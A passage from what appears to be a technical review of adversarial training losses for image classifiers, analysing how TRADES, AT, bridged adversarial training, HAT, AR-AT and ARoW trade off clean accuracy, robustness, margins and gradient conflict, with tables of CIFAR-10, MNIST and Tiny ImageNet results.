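They also observed that the clean loss and the KL term both approached zero on the training images during TRADES training. A clean loss near zero requires the true class's probability, and therefore the probability margin, to be near 1 on almost every image. So at a budget of 8/255, the KL term doesn't permanently prevent large margins on training images. The smaller margins that Kim and colleagues saw after 100 epochs might be due to shorter training or difficulty generalising to test images.

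### Measured distances to the boundary

Accuracy under attack at several budgets gives a rough distribution of the images' distances to the decision boundary. An image that is still classified correctly under AutoAttack at 12/255 is probably more than 12/255 from the boundary. Xu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested them at five budgets. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly at each.

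| Method | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.65 | 79.08 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 32.94 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 77.69 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 36.65 | 21.59 |

If we count misclassified images as distance zero and interpolate between the budgets, the median distance is about 8.6/255 for AT and 9.0/255 for TRADES. AT does better at the two smallest budgets only because it classifies more clean images correctly. Of the clean images each network classifies correctly, a larger share stays correctly classified under attack with TRADES at every budget. That comparison slightly favours TRADES, because it leaves out the images TRADES misclassifies, which are probably among the hardest to protect.

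Kim and colleagues also published accuracies at several budgets for networks trained with extra techniques. Weight perturbation trains against small changes to the weights as well as to the image, and weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights. This table gives the percentage of test images that each network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack at two test budgets.

| Training budget and technique | AT, 8/255 | TRADES, 8/255 | AT, 16/255 | TRADES, 16/255 |
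|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, extra images | 58.41 | 59.45 | 15.11 | 20.50 |
| 8/255, weight perturbation | 49.60 | 51.05 | 15.64 | 21.16 |
| 8/255, weight averaging | 48.05 | 48.61 | 12.82 | 15.93 |
| 16/255, extra images | 57.15 | 51.29 | 25.54 | 24.96 |
| 16/255, weight perturbation | 47.56 | 42.02 | 23.11 | 19.13 |

With training at 8/255, TRADES keeps the boundary beyond both distances for more images in all three comparisons, and its lead is larger at 16/255. Without these techniques, the order at 8/255 depends on the schedule. AT leads by 2.0 points with the cyclic schedule, and TRADES leads by 5.4 points at the end of the step-wise one. These results don't suggest that TRADES generally brings the boundary closer at the usual budget, even though it lowers the probability margin.

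When the training budget is 16/255, AT is ahead in both comparisons at both distances, and TRADES does leave fewer images far from the boundary. This fits Kim and colleagues' claim that the conflict grows with the budget, but unstable training at large budgets could have the same effect.

### Can the boundary be too far away?

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) argue in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* that adversarial training increases the margin more than necessary along some adversarial directions, and that this makes the network less accurate on clean images.

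Their remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds a third term to the TRADES loss. *HALO* (2025) describes how the method builds its extra training examples:

1. Find an adversarial perturbation δ for the image x, as in TRADES.
2. Ask an ordinary, non-robust network to label x + δ. This label is usually wrong.
3. Double the perturbation to get a helper example, x + 2δ, and train the robust network to give it that label.

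Suppose the image is a cat and the ordinary network classifies the attacked version as a dog. The TRADES terms train the robust network to output "cat" at x + δ, while the helper term trains it to output "dog" at x + 2δ. If both succeed, the boundary in the direction of δ lies between one and two budgets from the image.

In Xu and colleagues' results, attacks at twice the training budget failed on 16% of test images for the AT network and 22% for the TRADES network. If these images have no adversarial examples within that distance, they are more than twice the training budget from the boundary. By this measure, TRADES produces more excess margin than AT. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, because a network can be less confident about an image even when the image is far from the boundary.

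According to *HALO*, HAT has a better trade-off than TRADES at similar robust accuracy, but the size of the benefit is unclear. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) reports 86.12% clean accuracy and 51.75% accuracy under AutoAttack for HAT on WRN-34-10. Ngnawé and colleagues list a TRADES network of the same architecture at 84.92% and 53.08%. HAT's clean accuracy is therefore 1.2 points higher and its robust accuracy 1.3 points lower, though the training settings may also differ.

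### How to separate confidence from distance

A cleaner test would compare networks with the same architecture and training schedule that differ only in the strength of the KL term. Researchers could then measure two quantities on each test image that all the networks classify correctly.

One margin is the distance to the decision boundary, which FAB can estimate. Xu and colleagues found good approximations to the nearest boundary point for about 85% of correctly classified images when they ran FAB for 100 steps. They avoided batch normalisation in these measurements because it makes a network's boundary differ between training and testing.

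The other is the probability margin after calibration. A network is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out images, which removes an overall difference in confidence. If a stronger KL term only makes the network less confident, calibration should remove most of the gap in probability margins, and the distances to the decision boundary shouldn't shrink. If the stronger term moves the boundary closer, those distances will shrink whatever the scale of the logits.

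Kim and colleagues' gradient experiment would test the KL term more directly if it used an image's distance to the decision boundary instead of the probability margin. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the gradient of that distance with respect to the weights. The inner product of this gradient with the KL term's gradient would show whether a small step on the KL term moves the boundary towards the image or away from it. Xu and colleagues measured how whole AT and DyART updates move the boundary, but not how the separate terms of TRADES do.

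## Does removing the conflict make networks more robust?

If the KL term's pull on clean predictions limits robustness, weakening or blocking that pull should make networks more robust. Researchers have tried this in several ways. Clean accuracy usually rises, but robust accuracy at the standard budget of 8/255 changes much less and sometimes falls.

### How bridged adversarial training works

Kim and colleagues designed bridged adversarial training (BAT) to reduce the smoothness regulariser's tendency to shrink the margin. TRADES compares the prediction on the clean image directly with the prediction on the attacked one. BAT splits this comparison into smaller steps. For each batch of images, training goes as follows.

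1. Run PGD on the cross-entropy loss to find an attacked image x\* for each clean image x.
2. Divide the straight line from x to x\* into m equal steps. With m = 2, the usual setting, this adds one image halfway along, which carries half of the perturbation.
3. Compute the network's predictions at all m + 1 points.
4. Add up the KL divergences between neighbouring predictions, multiply the sum by β, and add the cross-entropy on the clean image.
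5. Adjust the weights to lower the total.

In symbols, the loss is

−log p_y(x) + β Σ KL(p_k‖p_(k+1)), for k = 0 to m − 1

where p_0 is the clean prediction and p_m is the attacked one. With m = 1 this is the TRADES loss. The extra pass through the network for the halfway image makes training about 8% slower.

The pull on the clean prediction now depends only on the first step, from the clean image to the halfway image. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, 0.78 on the halfway image and 0.6 on the attacked image. The bridged sum is 0.050 + 0.073 = 0.123, compared with 0.226 for the ordinary KL term. The logit gap that drives the pull on the clean prediction falls from 1.79 to 0.93.

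The other effects of the KL term shrink too. The table shows how fast gradient descent would change each logit in this example, before multiplying by β. Positive numbers favour the true class. Like the other single-image examples below, this is a new calculation, not a result from the BAT paper.

| | KL term | Bridged sum, m = 2 | KL term at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.226 | 0.123 | 0.113 |
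| Rate on the clean logit | −0.161 | −0.084 | −0.081 |
| Rate on the halfway logit | – | −0.028 | – |
| Rate on the attacked logit | +0.300 | +0.180 | +0.150 |
| Total, if the logits move together | +0.139 | +0.069 | +0.069 |

For this image, bridging has almost the same effect as halving β. If the logits move together, the ordinary KL term already increases the margin, and bridging halves that benefit.

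In general, splitting a small gap between the clean and attacked logits into m equal parts reduces the total KL divergence to 1/m of the original. The KL divergence for a small gap g is about ½p(1 − p)g², so each of the m terms is 1/m² as large. BAT with m = 2 and β = 5 therefore resembles TRADES with β = 2.5. If m keeps growing while β stays fixed, the smoothness penalty approaches zero.

When the gap between the clean and attacked outputs is large, BAT is not just TRADES with a smaller β. Suppose an image's true-class probability falls from 0.7 to 0.05 under attack, and the logit of the halfway image is midway between the clean and attacked logits. Bridging halves the size of the gradient on the clean logit, from 0.796 to 0.398, but cuts the gradient on the attacked logit by about two thirds, from 0.650 to 0.210. This difference doesn't obviously favour robustness.

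### The bound and the claim to be tighter

Kim and colleagues extend the TRADES theorem to the bridged loss. For two classes, a score function f and a suitable surrogate loss φ with φ(0) ≥ 1, they prove that

R_rob(f) − R\*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R\*_φ) + E Σ φ(β f(x_k) f(x_(k+1)))

where x_0 to x_m are the points on the path from the clean image to the attacked one. Only the last step of the proof is new. If an attack changes the sign of the score, at least one pair of neighbouring points must have scores of opposite sign. The loss for that pair is at least 1, so the sum counts every flipped image at least once.

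A second theorem compares the bridged sum with the ordinary KL term. It assumes that the true class's probability never rises along the path from the clean image to the attacked one. For two classes and one halfway point with probability p̃ and logit z̃, the comparison has an exact form:

bridged sum = KL(p‖p\*) − (p − p̃)(z̃ − z\*)

If the probability falls at both steps, both brackets are positive and the bridged sum is smaller. In the first example, the reduction is 0.12 × 0.86 = 0.103. If the probability instead dipped to 0.5 halfway and recovered to 0.6, the sum would be 0.39, which is larger than the original 0.226. Kim and colleagues checked this on trained networks. With a straight path and a cross-entropy attack, the bridged sum was smaller for about 80% of images. They expect the assumption to hold less often on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

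They conclude that their loss is tighter than that of TRADES, but this does not follow for the bound in the first theorem. That bound requires a loss of at least 1 whenever the prediction flips, and the KL divergence doesn't meet this condition. With a loss that does, such as the logistic loss with β = 1, bridging can loosen the bound. The smoothness part rises from 0.50 to 0.76 for the image whose prediction stays the same under attack, and falls from 3.71 to 1.84 for the image whose prediction flips.

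### Results

The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack for networks tested at the same budget they were trained with. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and budget | AT | TRADES | BAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.64 | 92.31 | 92.19 |
| MNIST, 0.45 | 11.35 | 0.53 | 76.09 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.87 | 48.90 | 52.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 24.24 | 14.63 | 25.06 |
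| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 23.70 | 23.28 | 23.98 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 8/255 | 11.52 | 12.03 | 12.53 |

BAT has the best result in every row except the first. Its lead over the better of the two older methods is usually small, but it does not fail at large budgets as TRADES does. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it also has the highest clean accuracy: 77.56%, compared with 72.43% for AT and 70.01% for TRADES. On MNIST at 0.45, its clean accuracy is 97.72%, slightly below the 99.42% of the TRADES network, which has almost no robustness.

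BAT also kept the average probability margin higher than TRADES did throughout training on CIFAR-10, as Kim and colleagues intended. Throughout, a step on the BAT loss would have raised the margin more than a step on the TRADES loss. However, the gain in robust accuracy came mostly from classifying more clean images correctly. In their analysis of trained networks at 8/255, the natural error was 14.9% for BAT and 17.8% for TRADES, while the boundary error was 28.8% for BAT and about 29.2% for TRADES.

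On MNIST at a budget of 0.35, BAT also produced a smoother network than TRADES, with an average KL divergence between clean and attacked predictions of 0.416 against 0.656. Its average margin was slightly larger (0.950 against 0.939). A weaker smoothness penalty would not normally make a network smoother, so BAT seems to make this problem easier to optimise.

### Does bridging just weaken the penalty?

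Kim and colleagues varied m and β separately on CIFAR-10. If bridging mainly divides β by m, networks with the same β/m should perform similarly.

| m | β | β/m | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 84.84 | 52.41 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.67 | 86.00 | 51.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 86.36 | 51.70 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 86.25 | 50.60 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 87.23 | 49.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 87.85 | 51.30 |

Clean accuracy follows β/m closely. Using five steps instead of two raised clean accuracy about as much as lowering β from 5 to 2. Robust accuracy was better with fewer steps, by 1.7 points in the last pair. So beyond two steps, more bridging had no advantage over a smaller β, even though it further weakens the pull on the clean prediction.

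A smaller β is a less convincing explanation for BAT's improvement over TRADES. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, lowering β in TRADES raised clean accuracy but reduced robust accuracy, whereas BAT improved both. Even with β = 1, BAT reached 89.71% accuracy on clean images and 49.11% under AutoAttack, both higher than TRADES with β = 5.

The result on MNIST at 0.45 is also hard to attribute to a smaller β, because TRADES failed at such budgets even with β = 1. The halfway image may be one reason BAT succeeded. Its perturbation is at most 0.225, a size at which TRADES trains successfully, so BAT gives the network an easier version of the task alongside the hard one. That could help training get started whether or not the KL term conflicts with the margin. The 76.09% figure also depends on the attack's strength, since the same network's accuracy under PGD-50 was 88.20%.

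### Other differences between BAT and TRADES

The two methods also use different attacks during training. BAT attacks the cross-entropy, while TRADES attacks the KL divergence. In the ablation on m, the row for m = 1 is identical to the TRADES result, so moving from m = 1 to m = 2 appears to change the attack as well as the loss.

Kim and colleagues also ran BAT with the KL attack in place of the cross-entropy attack. When they took the intermediate image from the straight line, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 52.41% to 51.37%, which is still 2.5 points above TRADES. When they took it from halfway through the attack, BAT was slightly more accurate with the KL attack than with the cross-entropy attack (51.89% against 51.56%). The choice of attack may therefore account for part of BAT's advantage, but probably not most of it. The published ablations don't include TRADES with a cross-entropy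 attack and β near 2.5, the control that would separate the explanations.

A simple mixture of the two older methods performs almost as well as BAT. Kim and colleagues trained networks on η times the AT loss plus 1 − η times the TRADES loss. With η = 0.75, the mixture reached 84.47% accuracy on clean images and 52.17% under AutoAttack, achieving more than 90% of BAT's gain over TRADES in robust accuracy. The KL term in the mixture still acts directly on the clean prediction, but at a quarter of its usual weight. Kim and colleagues point out that BAT's lead of 0.24 points is larger than the variation across three runs. But such a small lead makes it hard to argue that bridging is essential.

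The training set-up affects robustness more than the choice of loss does. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack for several set-ups, again with equal training and test budgets.

| Set-up | Budget | AT | TRADES | BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic schedule | 8/255 | 50.87 | 48.90 | 52.41 |
| Step-wise, best checkpoint | 8/255 | 50.39 | 49.25 | 51.68 |
| Step-wise, end of training | 8/255 | 44.61 | 50.05 | 46.28 |
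| Extra images | 8/255 | 58.41 | 59.45 | 59.54 |
| Weight perturbation | 8/255 | 49.60 | 51.05 | 50.42 |
| Weight averaging | 8/255 | 48.05 | 48.61 | 48.80 |
| Cyclic schedule | 16/255 | 24.24 | 14.63 | 25.06 |
| Step-wise, best checkpoint | 16/255 | 24.23 | 21.86 | 25.06 |
| Step-wise, end of training | 16/255 | 16.15 | 18.68 | 19.95 |
| Extra images | 16/255 | 25.54 | 24.96 | 27.70 |
| Weight perturbation | 16/255 | 23.11 | 19.13 | 24.13 |

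At 8/255, the ranking depends on when training stops. BAT leads at the best checkpoint but loses 5.4 points by the end of training, while TRADES improves slightly and finishes 3.8 points ahead of BAT. AT declines similarly to BAT. The full-strength KL term seems to protect against this late decline, and bridging loses that protection.

BAT's lead over TRADES almost disappears with extra images or weight averaging, and TRADES leads with weight perturbation. With extra images, BAT scored 59.54%, 38.07% and 20.86% at test budgets of 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, while TRADES scored 59.45%, 37.97% and 20.50%. Their clean accuracies were within 0.12 points of each other.

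At 16/255, BAT comes first in every row and beats TRADES by 1.3 to 10.4 points. This is the best evidence that BAT helps, and it fits the claim that the conflict grows with the budget. But AT is within about a point of BAT in three of the five rows, so much of BAT's lead over TRADES is due to how badly TRADES trains at this budget.

Kim and colleagues' TRADES baseline was also weak at 8/255. It reached 48.90% with WRN-28-10. Waseda and colleagues' TRADES networks reached 48.54% with the much smaller ResNet-18 and 51.75% with the slightly deeper WRN-34-10. Ngnawé and colleagues list a TRADES WRN-34-10 at 53.08%, above BAT's best result without extra techniques. Architecture and training differ between these papers, but the results suggest that better training can improve TRADES as much as bridging did.

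### Blocking the clean side completely

Waseda and colleagues tested the conflict more directly with a stop-gradient, which treats one quantity as a constant when computing the gradient. They applied it to the clean side of the smoothness term, so the term could move the attacked features towards the clean ones but not the reverse. Their loss also included cross-entropy on both the clean and the attacked images.

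Without the stop-gradient, the gradients of the smoothness and classification losses opposed each other in more than 40% of the network's parameters. Training on only the clean side of the smoothness term produced a strong conflict, while training on only the adversarial side removed most of it. This supports the idea that the clean side causes the conflict.

Removing the conflict did not make the network more robust. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the stop-gradient raised the cosine similarity between the two gradients from 0.06 to 0.68, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.50% to 45.21%. The gradient through the clean side had also been helping to keep the two sets of features close, and without it they moved further apart.

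Waseda and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation. These layers rescale their inputs using the mean and variance of the current batch, which differ between clean and attacked images. Layers shared by both kinds of image end up with statistics that suit neither. The remedy is to train with separate normalisation layers for each kind and to use the attacked-image layers at test time. With separate layers, the stop-gradient raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.96% to 49.30%.

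They repeated the comparison on another architecture and on CIFAR-100. The table shows how many percentage points the stop-gradient added or removed.

| Network and dataset | Clean, shared layers | AutoAttack, shared layers | Clean, separate layers | AutoAttack, separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.46 | −1.29 | +1.16 | +1.34 |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | +0.35 | +0.87 | +1.14 | +0.67 |
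| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | +1.32 | +0.49 | +4.63 | −0.20 |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-100 | +0.12 | −0.96 | +5.15 | +0.14 |

With shared normalisation layers, blocking the clean side sometimes raises robust accuracy and sometimes lowers it. With separate layers, blocking the clean side always raises clean accuracy, by as much as 5 points, but raises robust accuracy by 0.5 points on average. Separate layers on their own raise robust accuracy by 1.5 to 6.1 points, so normalisation matters more for robustness than the conflict between gradients.

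Waseda and colleagues took a trained ResNet-18 and switched to the normalisation layers for clean images at test time, leaving all other weights unchanged. Clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, but accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 52.13% to 1.98%.

These experiments penalise differences between internal features, not between predictions. Waseda and colleagues also tried the same changes on TRADES, where they found that the gradients conflict in many layers. Their modified versions add cross-entropy on the attacked images and swap the order of the two predictions in the KL term. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

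| Version | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRADES | 81.25 | 48.54 |
| Modified, with stop-gradient only | 80.90 | 49.93 |
| Modified, with separate normalisation only | 82.13 | 48.97 |
| Modified, with both | 85.62 | 48.58 |

Waseda and colleagues say that the version with both the stop-gradient and separate normalisation is more accurate and more robust than TRADES, but its robust accuracy is only 0.04 points higher. When normalisation is separate, adding the stop-gradient raises clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowers robust accuracy by 0.4 points. The version with the stop-gradient and shared normalisation is the most robust but the least accurate on clean images.

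This pattern makes sense if the clean side mainly lowers the network's confidence in correct clean predictions. Blocking it then lets the network classify more clean images correctly, without necessarily moving the decision boundary further from the images it already got right.

The full method, AR-AT, also penalises differences at several layers and adds a small network that predicts the clean features from the attacked ones. On WRN-34-10, AR-AT reached 90.89% on clean images and 50.77% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.33% and 51.75% for TRADES. Its clean accuracy was more than six points higher and its robust accuracy about one point lower, which many users would accept. With weight averaging, AR-AT reached 90.06% and 54.03%, but the comparison doesn't include TRADES with the same averaging.

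Waseda and colleagues think the same mechanism explains the success of methods that take their clean predictions from a separate teacher network. With two networks, the attacked images can't affect the weights that produce the clean predictions, and each network has its own normalisation layers. One such method, LBGAT, scored 85.50% and 49.26% on ResNet-18, close to the modified TRADES with both changes. In *D2R* (2025), the network similarly learns from a guide model's clean predictions, using a combination of KL divergence and squared error.

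### Rebalancing the gradients

Other methods keep the clean side of the KL term but change how much influence it has. In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) change how the gradients are combined, not the loss. At each step, they compute the clean-loss gradient g_c, the adversarial-loss gradient g_a, and the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is below a chosen value γ, they add just enough of g_c to g_a to raise the cosine to γ. If it is above γ, they use g_c alone.

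Suppose γ is 0.8 and the two gradients have equal length. The update is g_a plus 1.33 times g_c if they are at right angles, and g_a plus 1.67 times g_c if they partly oppose each other, with a cosine of −0.6. When TRADES supplies the adversarial loss, this keeps the full gradient of that loss and counteracts it by putting more weight on the clean loss, which is similar to lowering β whenever the conflict becomes severe.

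Xue and colleagues report that this improves both clean and robust accuracy with several adversarial losses, including TRADES. They measure the conflict by ‖g_c‖ · ‖g_a‖ · (1 − cos), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and prove an upper bound on it that grows with the square of the attack budget. A growing bound doesn't mean that the conflict itself grows, but the conflict grew almost quadratically in an experiment with a linear classifier on two MNIST digits, where they could compute the worst attack exactly.

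That experiment used only cross-entropy on clean and attacked images, so a conflict that grows with the budget can arise without any KL term. Finding such a conflict in TRADES therefore doesn't show that its smoothness term in particular is the cause.

Cui and colleagues modify the KL term itself. The term has the same gradients as two losses added together, and one of these, the squared difference between logit gaps, normally changes only the clean prediction. Their improved version lets it change the attacked prediction as well. It also bases the weights on each image's class instead of the image's own prediction, which makes the weights less sensitive to individual mistakes. The new loss still acts on the clean prediction, but it acts more strongly on the attacked prediction than before. Cui and colleagues report state-of-the-art results with it, which is evidence that a method can do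 well without removing the effect on the clean prediction.

A third option is to vary the strength of the KL term from image to image. ARoW, the method introduced in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023), multiplies each image's KL term by 2λ(1 − p\*_y), where p\*_y is the true class's probability on the attacked image. With λ = 3, an image gets a weight of 2.4 if that probability is 0.6, and 5.7 if it is 0.05. TRADES with β = 6 gives every image a weight of 6.

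ARoW scales both sides of the KL gradient by the same weight. Because that weight depends on p\*_y, it also pushes up the true class's probability on the attacked image. The clean-side pull weakens a lot for images the network still classifies correctly under attack, but hardly at all for images whose prediction flips, where the pull is strongest.

On CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10 and weight averaging, ARoW reached 87.65% accuracy on clean images and 55.15% under AutoAttack. TRADES reached 85.86% and 54.31%, and HAT, which uses helper examples to limit excess margin, reached 86.98% and 54.63%. ARoW also softens the training labels slightly. Without that, it scored 86.83% and 55.01%, so the weighting accounts for most of its gain over TRADES.

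ARoW's gains were mainly on the images it was meant to protect. Yang, Kong and Kim sorted test images by the probability that an AT network assigned to the true class under attack. In the least robust group, 357 images were classified correctly under PGD-10 with ARoW and 317 with TRADES. In the most robust group, the counts were nearly equal, at 3,529 and 3,524. ARoW leaves the clean-side pull on easily flipped images nearly intact, so if that pull were a serious obstacle, ARoW should have done worse.

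*RegMix* (2025) avoids the question by leaving the clean prediction out of its KL terms. It compares predictions on two attacked versions of each image, one of which starts from an earlier perturbation, and penalises the divergence in both directions.

### Where TRADES-type losses stand now

TRADES is still in use despite the possible conflict. Kim and colleagues note that the best-performing model in 2023 combined TRADES with training images generated by a diffusion model. In an overview of current defences, *DASH* (2026) presents later robust models as refinements of AT and TRADES. Teymourian and colleagues (2026) still describe adversarial training as a leading defence.

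More data has helped much more than changes to the loss. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most impressive recent gains came from extra or generated images, and that other methods have improved the best robust accuracy by only about one percentage point a year since 2018. Similarly, Kim and colleagues' TRADES network scored 48.90% without extra data, and the same architecture reached 59.45% with 500,000 additional images and a longer training schedule. Bridging gained 3.5 points without extra data.

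Wang and colleagues also found that networks trained with different losses fail on largely the same images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with AT, TRADES and two other methods, and attacked each with PGD-10. For more than 80% of the test images, the attack fooled either all four networks or none, and for up to 40% it fooled all four. The choice among these four losses therefore changed the outcome for fewer than one image in five, even though AT and TRADES differ in margin and smoothness.
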